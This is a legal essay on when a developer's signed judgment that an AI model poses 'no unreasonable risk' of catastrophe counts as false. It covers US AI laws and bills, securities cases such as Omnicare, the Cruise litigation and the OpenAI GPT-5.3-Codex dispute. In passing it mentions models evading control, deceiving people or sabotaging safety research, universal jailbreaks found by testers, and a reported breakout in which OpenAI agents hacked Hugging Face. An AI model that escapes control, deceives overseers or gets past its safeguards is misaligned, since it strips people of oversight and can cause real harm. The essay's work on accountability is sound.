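# When a sworn judgment about uncertain AI catastrophe risk counts as false

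## What AI developers are asked to certify about catastrophic risk

Lawmakers in the United States have begun to require companies that build the most capable AI models to put statements about catastrophic risk in writing. Some of these statements describe what a company did, such as which tests it ran. Others give a verdict on the model itself. Suppose an officer of an AI developer signs this one:

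"In our judgment, this model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm."

An AI developer's certification about catastrophic risk is an attestation, meaning a signed statement by a named person or company, made to an authority or the public, that something is true. If a catastrophe follows, or if internal emails later show that the safety team disagreed, a judge or regulator may have to decide whether the statement was false. American courts have faced the same problem for decades with statements about other uncertain matters, often in cases about what companies told their investors. The tests those courts developed are the likely starting point for AI.

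### Why the sentence is hard to call false

The sworn statement concerns a rare event that has not happened yet. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe in its first year on the market. The year will probably pass without one, and from the outside it will look the same as a far safer model's first year. A catastrophe would be better evidence against the officer, but it would not settle the matter, because people sometimes take small risks for good reasons and are unlucky.

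A risk is "unreasonable" if it is greater than the governing legal standard allows, and this cannot be measured with an instrument. Two officers can agree that the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand and still disagree about whether to accept it, without either having miscalculated.

The evidence can also be disputed. A safety test shows only what a model did for one group of testers, using the methods they tried in the weeks they had, and someone more skilled or patient might get it to do more. Even Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary that defends such legislation against its critics, accepted that developers find it difficult to draw out everything a frontier model can do.

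The officer also hedged with the phrase "in our judgment," which makes the sentence a report of what the company believes. The company could sincerely hold that belief and still be wrong.

An officer still cannot sign if she does not believe the statement, if the tests behind it never took place, or if she left out a test that went badly. Lawyers have different terms for these wrongs.

### The legal vocabulary

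A statement of fact can be checked. For example, the developer's records would show whether "We ran 400 tests for help with biological weapons" is true. The specimen sentence is an opinion statement because it conveys the speaker's belief or judgment, not certainty about a fact. In practice, the two are mixed. An officer who writes "on the strength of our 400 tests, we judge the risk to be reasonable" has given an opinion with an embedded statement of fact, which can be false even if the opinion is honest.

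A statement can be false in two ways. It is subjectively false if the speaker did not believe it. An officer who privately thinks the model is dangerous but signs the certification anyway has made a subjectively false statement, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A statement is objectively false if it was untrue or, in the case of a judgment, if it fell outside what the evidence allowed. How far courts accept that a judgment can be objectively false is one of the harder questions.

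A half-truth misleads by leaving out facts the audience needs to understand it correctly. For example, a developer might accurately report that two outside teams examined its model but not mention that one of them advised against release.

Whether a false statement matters legally depends partly on its materiality, meaning its importance to the decision of the person or authority it is addressed to. A wrong list of supported languages in a risk report would rarely be material to a regulator worried about weapons, but a wrong test result probably would be. Fraud laws usually also require scienter, a guilty state of mind, which in most cases means that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

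It also matters whether a statement is sworn, certified or merely published. A sworn statement is made under oath or under penalty of perjury. In California and in the federal courts, a written declaration "under penalty of perjury" has the force of an oath, even without a notary. The person who signs it risks personal prosecution for a deliberate lie. A certified statement is one that a named officer or auditor vouches for by signature but not under oath, although a "certification under penalty of perjury" is sworn. A merely published statement is one that a company posts on its website, often with no individual's name on it.

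The law still applies when a company chooses the least formal of these. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can be a crime with or without an oath, and consumer and securities laws cover much of what companies publish. The claim about the model in the specimen sentence is the same whether an officer swears to it or a communications team posts it. The form mainly changes who answers for the statement, to whom, and what they risk.

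### How California dropped the oath

California came close to requiring a sworn version of the specimen sentence in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or with similar performance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes the March version, which contained the original scheme. Before training a model, a developer had to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included enabling a mass-casualty weapon or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks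 on critical infrastructure.

A developer that reached this conclusion would have had to certify it under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and explain its basis. The developer would then have been exempt from many of the bill's other duties. It would have sworn to the model's safety before the model existed.

By its April 16, 2024 version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A developer could claim the exemption before training if the planned model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or was already exempt, and would have no greater general capability than that model. It could also claim the exemption after training, based on capability tests, and then had to submit the test methods and results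 with its sworn certification. A developer that made a good-faith error could stay in compliance by reporting it in time and taking the model out of operation.

For models without an exemption, the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, instead had to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the developer complied with the relevant section of the bill. That section also barred developers from training or releasing a model if an "unreasonable risk" remained that someone could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. An officer who swore to full compliance was therefore implicitly swearing to something very like the specimen sentence. The certification also had to include an assessment of the risk that the developer's own safety protocol might prove insufficient, so the officer would have sworn to compliance and set out the grounds for doubt in the same document.

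Opponents objected to the oath. According to Brookings, the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their work. Other critics wrote that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". Wiener replied, "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." Wiener had the stronger legal argument, because perjury in California requires that the person knew the statement was false, and the critics were treating a failed forecast as a lie. The critics also had a more practical worry that an ambitious prosecutor could threaten a company with a perjury charge even if a conviction was unlikely. Brookings reports this worry without dismissing it.

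As a concession, the legislature removed the penalty of perjury and left false filings to California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Brookings doubted that this would change much in practice, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win even fewer convictions. That argument is fair about convictions but less relevant to how carefully an officer reads a document before signing it.

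The legislature also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". In the April text, a developer's safety protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a hazardous model, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. The bill's opponents often described this as a demand for proof, although by the time of the Caltech letter the text stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The new wording shifted the test from how confident anyone can be in a result to how the developer behaved, which courts have centuries of practice in judging. Brookings thought the change would probably mean less rigor on safety and more legal certainty.

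As passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a statement of compliance for the state attorney general. The statement was due within 30 days of a model's first release or other substantive use, and every year after that. It had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, which materials the officer had reviewed, what testing supported the statement, and which outside parties the developer had relied on. An investigator could have checked each of those things. The bill also kept its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so the signed statement still implied a judgment that the model posed no such risk, although the statement was no longer sworn.

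Under the bill, the attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations, but only if a violation had caused harm or theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A false compliance statement that did none of these would not have triggered these penalties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

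### What the law requires as of December 2026

Exactly one year later Newsom signed a successor, also by Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains the definition of catastrophic risk that New York later adopted and that the main federal bill follows closely. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also play a particular part in that incident:

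- It provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

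This definition makes "catastrophic harm" in the specimen sentence fairly precise. Thousands of unrelated frauds committed with a model's help, costing $2 billion in total, would fall outside it because no single incident passes the threshold. "Unreasonable" is less precise, since SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. Each large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) writes its own thresholds into a frontier AI framework, its published rules for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The developer must then follow those rules.

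Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish the framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are not public. The law does not require anyone to sign or swear to these documents, or to write the specimen sentence. The sentence would fit naturally in a summary of results, though, and a developer that includes it there becomes subject to another rule.

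That rule bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from the developer's frontier models or about how it manages that risk. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The ban is not limited to the required documents, so on its face it also covers a blog post or an executive's interview. A second ban, for large developers, covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The ban on false statements about risk applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause names only the large ones.

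New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments bring the act into line with California's SB 53. The act now has the same ban on false statements as SB 53, with the same exception. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the original act forbade developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements in the documents it required. The final text omits "knowingly", so the state does not have to prove knowledge as part of the violation, and honest developers must rely on the exception for protection.

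Penalties in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. That office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

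The act does not require an oath on the disclosure statement, but it lets the office set the form, and the office could add a signed or sworn declaration. That declaration would not cover a judgment about risk unless the office also required more information, since the statute lists only the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact persons. A developer that fails to correct false information in the statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

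Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027, as Chip Dispatch noted. Lawmakers passed it to make the largest AI models more transparent and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add outside examiners, which neither California nor New York requires. Developers would publish reports much like California's and could not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in them. This ban is narrower than the states' bans because it requires knowledge and covers only the report. It also has a good-faith exception and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues.

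The statement closest to the specimen sentence in any of these texts would come from an outside verifier rather than the developer. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". At least every six months, the organization's lead partner would sign a report and certify that it is accurate and omits no material information, that the organization was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the rules. The developer would then describe how it is responding to any recommendations. Within seven days, the verifier would have to deliver a signed opinion giving its "professional judgment" on whether those actions are adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a test that weighs a model's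 expected benefits against its risks.

The bill would require a named person to sign a verdict on catastrophic risk, though not under oath. It forbids the verifier to knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission, and the Commerce Department could revoke the verifier's license. The bill's section on verification sets daily fines for developers but none for verifiers. It also shields verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The person who comes closest to signing the specimen sentence would therefore risk less by being wrong than the company whose model it concerns.

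| Law or bill | Who speaks | To whom | Oath or signature | Consequence of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 draft | Developer; for models without an exemption, the chief technology officer or above | Frontier Model Division | Oath | Perjury charge; civil penalties |
| SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | Chief technology officer or above | State attorney general | Signature | Civil liability; larger penalties only with harm, theft or an imminent threat |
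| SB 53 (in force) | Developer | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Neither | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | Public; Department of Financial Services | Neither in the statute | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for uncorrected registration details |
| FRONTIER Act bill, developers | Developer | Public; Commerce Department | Neither | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
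| FRONTIER Act bill, verifiers | Lead partner of the outside verifier | Developer; Commerce Department | Signature | Loss of license |

Among the texts in the table, only the abandoned draft of SB 1047 would have put anyone under oath. SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid false statements without requiring anyone to personally vouch for a model.

Congress could still change this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If passed, it would bar states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident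 reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute this clause targets.

Senators were discussing a different approach the same month, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under a federal duty of care, the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Someone at the company would probably have to sign the response.

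## Separating the facts from the opinions in the statement

Before a judge or regulator can decide whether a signed statement about an AI model is false, they have to work out what the statement asserts. American courts are much less willing to call an opinion false than a statement of fact, so it matters a lot which parts of the statement are fact and which are opinion. The leading case on the difference concerns a company that supplied medicines to nursing homes.

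### The company that believed it was obeying the law

Omnicare was the largest provider of pharmacy services to nursing home residents in the United States. To sell stock to the public, it had to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if that document contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or omits a material fact that readers need to avoid being misled. Buyers do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

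The dispute in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2015) was over two sentences in a filing. Omnicare said it believed that its contracts and pharmacy practices complied with federal and state law, and that its contracts with drug makers that paid it rebates were "legally and economically valid arrangements". The filing also warned that several states had acted against manufacturers over payments to pharmacies, and that the federal government had expressed "significant concerns" about some rebates.

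The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that the payments were illegal kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the stock also sued. They noted that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that a contract carried a "heightened risk" of liability. But they said expressly that they were not alleging fraud, so nobody disputed that Omnicare believed what it had written.

The trial court dismissed the case because the funds had not claimed that Omnicare's officers knew they were breaking the law. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed, ruling that the funds only had to allege that the belief was objectively false, even if the officers sincerely held it. The Second and Ninth Circuits, by contrast, had required investors to prove both that the opinion was wrong and that the speaker did not hold it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* (2016).

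The Supreme Court adopted neither position. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for seven justices, held that an opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. Adding "I think" to "the coffee is hot" changes an expression of certainty into one that admits the speaker could be mistaken.

In Kagan's longer example, a chief executive says that her company's TVs have the highest resolution on the market. If a competitor released a sharper TV a month earlier, she has made an untrue statement of fact, even if she didn't know. If she instead says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, and she does believe it, her statement is still true. Kagan wrote that Section 11 is not an invitation for investors to "Monday morning quarterback an issuer's opinions."

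On this reasoning, a catastrophe would not by itself make the example sentence from the previous section false. An officer who signed "In our judgment, this model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm" would have reported a judgment, and she could have held that judgment even if a catastrophe followed.

### How an opinion can still create liability

The Court still left investors three ways to win a claim based on an opinion, and it sent the case back so that the lower courts could consider one of them.

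Stating an opinion creates liability if the speaker does not hold it. Anyone who says "I believe" asserts at least one fact, that she holds the belief. If a TV executive says she believes her company's sets rank first but knows they rank second, she has made a false statement about what she believes.

The same idea appeared earlier in *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered a bank merger that would pay minority shareholders $42 a share. The directors recommended the price as "high" and "fair". Sandberg, a shareholder, alleged that they believed neither and only wanted to keep their seats on the board. A jury found that her shares were worth $60 each and awarded her the difference of $18 a share.

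The directors argued that a word like "high" is too indefinite to be false. The Court disagreed, describing statements of belief as "factual in two senses", because they are claims about both what the speaker thinks and the subject itself. In a commercial setting, people expect a word like "high" to be based on facts, and the facts here gave it little support. The directors had said that $42 was above the bank's book value, but counting the bank's real estate at its current value eliminated that premium. They had also called $42 a premium over the market price without saying that the bank's parent company dominated a thin market in the shares. Sandberg still lost, because the merger did not need the minority's votes and the Court would not extend the right to sue to shareholders whose votes were not needed.

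The Court said in *Virginia Bankshares*, and repeated in *Omnicare*, that disbelief is not enough for liability if the opinion happens to be right. If the TV executive thinks she is lying but her TVs really are the sharpest, investors cannot recover, because the statement did not mislead them about the TVs. It is less clear that this limit should carry over to AI. A regulator who reads a risk report wants to know what the developer's own experts think, partly because nobody can check the conclusion directly. An officer who swears the model is safe while privately considering it dangerous deprives the regulator of useful evidence, even if the model turns out to be fine.

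Liability can also come from a false factual claim inside the opinion. Suppose the executive explains her belief by adding that the company's TVs use a patented technology that no competitor has. Her belief may be sincere, but if the company has no such technology, her statement contains a false factual claim. An AI developer would make the same mistake by citing an evaluation that never took place.

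Finally, an honest opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis. The Court's example was a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Investors know legal opinions can be wrong, but they expect this one to rest on some legal inquiry. They would also have reason to complain if the company had ignored its lawyers' contrary advice, or knew that the federal government took the opposite view.

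The Court kept this basis for liability narrow. A speaker does not have to disclose every fact that points the other way, since people understand that opinions often involve weighing competing evidence. In an example that Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* describes, a company whose opinion rested on several legal reviews would not necessarily mislead anyone by failing to mention one junior lawyer's doubts. Readers also have to consider the statement's hedges and disclaimers and the customs of the industry, as LexBlog notes. Investors have to identify particular missing facts about what the company knew or did, and cannot simply complain that it failed to explain itself. Courts have since had to decide how much contrary evidence a speaker can leave out.

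### Vague praise and forecasts

Some statements, such as "We are deeply committed to safety," are too vague to count as true or false. Lawyers call them puffery, meaning praise so general that no reasonable person would rely on it. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) observe in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that courts often treat generalized statements about safety, compliance or responsible governance as puffery.

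Whether a statement is puffery depends on whether there are facts behind it to check, which is why "high" was not puffery in *Virginia Bankshares*. In August 2025, a federal trial court in California considered a similar statement by an electric car company, which had told investors that demand for its vehicles was high. The investors alleged that this "demand" was a backlog of refundable preorders that customers could cancel without penalty. According to Mondaq's *Central District of California Denies Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*, the court let the claim proceed. On the same day, the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind that court, affirmed the dismissal of a different investor suit in *Sneed v. Talphera*. The trial court later refused to end the car company's case early.

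An AI developer would have some trouble defending "no unreasonable risk" as puffery. The phrase might pass as general reassurance on a marketing page, but in a legally required report, next to the results of a risk assessment, it looks like the conclusion of that assessment. A regulator would be entitled to take it seriously.

Forecasts are a kind of opinion too, because nobody can know the future when they speak. Federal securities law gives them extra protection in private lawsuits. A company is generally not liable for a forward-looking statement if it attached meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot show that the speaker knew the statement was false. That protection does not cover accompanying claims about the present. "Next year's model will be safer because we have doubled our safety staff" is part forecast and part factual claim about hiring.

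Bloomberg Law describes a case whose disputed statements mixed fact and opinion. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, executives at ATP Oil & Gas called the company's finances "strong" and "sound" and predicted that it could pay its debts for at least twelve months. The company declared bankruptcy in August 2012. A federal court in Louisiana dismissed the investors' fraud claims because the investors had not shown that the executives knew or recklessly ignored the truth. The court also noted that *Omnicare* had left the protection for forecasts unchanged.

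The specimen sentence is in the present tense, so it is not quite a forecast. The risk a model "poses" exists on the day the officer signs, even though any harm would come later. Securities law's protection for forecasts would not help a developer against California's attorney general anyway, because it covers only private suits under the securities laws.

### Terms with a fixed technical meaning

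A speaker has much less room for judgment when an industry has already defined the term she uses. A recent example involves Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. On October 2, 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

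In *Shamoon v. GM*, GM's investors alleged that GM, Cruise and several executives had misled them about the technology, and that Cruise and its chief executive had then misled the public about the crash. In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar of the federal court in eastern Michigan decided which claims could proceed. At that stage a judge has to assume that the investors' allegations are true, so her opinion, available on FindLaw as *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, is about what the statements meant and whether the allegations, if true, would contradict them.

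Executives had repeatedly called the cars "fully driverless" and "fully autonomous". The investors took this to mean the cars needed no human help, which was untrue. Cruise allegedly had 1.5 workers for every vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kumar concluded that reasonable investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. GM's executives had consistently explained it that way. Cruise and the press had disclosed the use of remote operators, and under California's regulations, driverless cars were expected to have them. The cars did run without a driver inside, so Kumar dismissed the investors' claims about these statements.

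"Level 4," by contrast, is a defined term from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) taxonomy of driving automation. A Level 4 system must perform the entire task of driving within the conditions it is designed for. When something goes wrong, it must also bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that remote operators directed the cars 2–4% of the time, and that cars often stalled in traffic, blocked emergency vehicles and had to wait for employees to retrieve them. If these allegations were true, the cars did not meet the definition.

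Kumar let the Level 4 claims proceed against Cruise, its chief executive Kyle Vogt and its chief operating officer Wayne West, who had received regular reports on these problems. She dismissed the same claims against GM and its executives because the investors had not shown that GM or its executives knew, or should have known, that the cars fell short of Level 4.

Both sets of claims described the same cars and remote operators in different words. Pao and colleagues conclude that a company that borrows a term from a recognized standard turns what might otherwise be puffery into a testable claim. That is right about "Level 4", but Kumar did not dismiss "fully driverless" as puffery. She gave it a definite meaning, based on how the companies had used it, and found nothing showing that the cars failed to meet it. If Cruise had secretly kept safety drivers in its cars, "fully driverless" could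 also have been false.

Two other phrases in the case are relevant to drafting statements about AI. Dan Ammann, an earlier chief executive of Cruise, had said that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop". Kumar thought investors could reasonably take this to mean no human input at all, but she dismissed the claim because the investors had not adequately alleged that Ammann knew otherwise. GM's chief executive had also said that Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers. The challenge to that statement failed because the investors described the cars' erratic driving but gave no comparable information about human drivers. Similarly, anyone challenging a developer's claim that its model is "safer than its competitors" would need evidence about the competitors.

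The companies' dealings with regulators mattered most in the claims about the crash. Cruise told reporters that the car stopped after the impact, and it circulated a video that ended before the dragging. The public got the full account from Cruise only on October 24, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits. According to Pao and colleagues, the court compared the companies' statements with the regulatory record and found the gaps enough to plead both falsity and scienter.

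Kumar used the regulators' record mainly as evidence of what Cruise and Vogt intended, since nobody disputed that the press statements were misleading. Cruise and Vogt had told some regulators about the dragging but withheld the full video from others, and she saw "no legitimate reason" for doing so. She let the claims over the press statements proceed against both defendants.

Even the narrower version matters to AI developers. If a confidential summary that a developer sends California under SB 53 describes a worrying test result that its public report omits, the attorney general can compare the two. The comparison would show that the company knew about the result, but it would not prove that the public report was false.

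The claims against Cruise have outlasted those against GM. In February 2026, Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers because they had not made the statements still in dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) and *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss. In late May the investors asked her to certify their suit as a class action, according to Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al*. Nobody had proved by then that Cruise's cars fell short of Level 4.

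### When the company writes its own definition

AI has no industry-wide standard equivalent to the SAE's levels, so SB 53 relies on the definitions in each developer's own framework. This works well enough unless people disagree about what a framework means.

On February 5, 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold, but could not rule it out.

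The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group read those rules as requiring special safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity, in case the model itself deceived people, sabotaged safety research or otherwise went wrong. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

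OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the existing wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every internal deployment of a High-rated model needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

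A lot depends on the wording, because OpenAI also said in the system card that its monitoring of internal use was not yet adequate for the kind of safeguards report at issue. OpenAI came close to admitting the violation if the Midas Project's reading is right, but it did not need that report yet if its own reading is right.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model had shown none in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. But it conceded in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

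The disagreement over what the framework required is about the meaning of a text, and a judge would not have to accept OpenAI's reading just because OpenAI wrote it. A judge following Kumar's approach would ask how a reasonable reader would have understood the words at the time. GM could point to years of consistent explanations of "fully driverless", but OpenAI's note appeared in the same document that announced the High rating, so it is weaker evidence of what readers had understood before. Whether the model had long-range autonomy is closer to an opinion, with embedded facts about which proxy tests OpenAI ran and how the model did.

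OpenAI's spokesperson also told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." Omnicare wrote nearly the same thing about its contracts. If OpenAI sincerely believed the statement and based it on a proper legal review, then under *Omnicare* it would not become false just because a court later preferred the Midas Project's reading.

The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action appears to have become public by December 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. The company was also rewriting its safety rules that month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The stated reason was a breakout by OpenAI's own agents, which then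 hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, rather than the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. New wording could prevent the same argument over future models, but it would not settle what the old wording required in February.

### Taking the specimen sentence apart

The specimen sentence contains few facts. "In our judgment" is a factual claim about what the company believes. "This model" identifies what the judgment is about, which matters if the developer later changes the model or removes a safeguard. "Poses no unreasonable risk" is the opinion. "Catastrophic harm" sets the opinion's scope, and in a document filed under SB 53, a reader would probably take the phrase to mean "catastrophic risk" as that law defines it.

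Developers often want to sound more convincing than that. Suppose the officer signs this instead:

"Based on testing by independent experts, we believe this model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, as our framework defines it."

| Words | Kind of claim | What would make them false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| "Based on" | Embedded fact | The company made its decision before the results arrived, or for other reasons |
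| "testing" | Embedded fact | Nobody ran the tests, or the testers had a different version of the model |
| "by independent experts" | Embedded fact, with some judgment | The testers worked for the developer or knew little about the risks in question |
| "we believe" | Fact about the speaker's mind | The company did not hold the belief |
| "this model" | Fact | The developer released something materially different |
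| "poses no unreasonable risk" | Opinion | A wrong conclusion is not enough under *Omnicare*; disbelief or a misleading omission could be |
| "catastrophic harm, as our framework defines it" | Term with a fixed meaning | The framework's definition covers less than the reader would expect, and the company does not explain this |

The phrase "based on" makes a factual claim that is easy to overlook. *Virginia Bankshares* treated a statement of someone's reasons as a claim of fact, because minutes and other records can show whether those were the real reasons. If executives set the release date a week before reading the experts' report, their judgment was not based on the testing, however good the testing was.

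"Independent" is harder to classify as fact or opinion. Most people would agree that a developer's employee is not independent, but an outside laboratory that gets half its income from the developer is a closer call. A company that calls such a laboratory independent without mentioning the income risks misleading its readers.

The longer sentence gives a challenger more to check, so a cautious lawyer would prefer the short one. But the short one can still mislead. A regulator who reads only that an officer judges a model acceptably safe will assume that somebody tested it, just as investors in the Court's example assume that a company consulted a lawyer before calling its conduct lawful. If nobody tested the model, the officer's statement misleads the regulator in the same way that the company's statement misleads investors when it hasn't consulted a lawyer.

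OpenAI made a real statement of this kind in its system card. It acknowledged that people might discover new universal jailbreaks (methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests) after release. It then gave its judgment of that risk, writing "We believe this risk to be sufficiently minimized". It reasoned in part that such jailbreaks would be challenging to find and that its monitoring could still catch people who used them.

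"Sufficiently minimized" is an opinion, and the existence of the monitoring system is an embedded fact. The claim that jailbreaks would be challenging to find is a forecast, and the card included some evidence against it. Testers had found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours on one layer of the safeguards, using earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about ten hours. A skeptical reader could reasonably conclude that the risk was not sufficiently minimized, but it would be difficult to argue that OpenAI had misled that reader by omission, because OpenAI disclosed the contrary evidence in the card.

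### How much "we believe" protects the speaker

The words "we believe" protect an honest speaker whose judgment turns out to be wrong, but not a speaker who is lying about the belief. They also don't shield factual claims embedded in the statement. According to Bloomberg Law, lawyers widely assumed before *Omnicare* that an opinion could not create liability unless the speaker disbelieved it.

Adding "we believe" also affects some sentences more than others. It changes little in "The model poses no unreasonable risk", because "unreasonable" already expresses a judgment. The literal meaning of "We ran 400 tests" changes more, since the sentence now allows for a mistake. But the developer has the records, and a reader would expect someone to have checked them. If nobody did, "we believe we ran 400 tests" is misleading about its basis, even if the officer sincerely thought the number was right.

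There is also some doubt about how far *Omnicare* applies outside Section 11. Bloomberg Law found that within a year of the decision, most courts to consider the question had extended it to securities fraud claims, which require scienter, although few explained why. The court in the ATP case thought *Omnicare* did not directly apply to such claims and used it only for guidance.

California's AI law, SB 53, forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk and does not mention facts. Section 11 punishes untrue statements "of a material fact", and Kagan relied heavily on that phrase. She noted that if Congress had banned untrue statements without that qualification, the ban would have included opinions. California's attorney general could therefore argue that SB 53 covers a false opinion, even one the company sincerely held.

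A developer could reasonably reply that people understand the difference between "X is true" and "we believe X is true" whatever a statute says. *Omnicare* interpreted a federal law, so California's courts do not have to follow it when interpreting SB 53. If they read the ban to cover opinions, "we believe" would protect an honest developer much less than it protected Omnicare. The developer would have to rely on SB 53's exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, which would not apply if the officer did not believe what she signed.

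## Deciding whether the signer believed the statement

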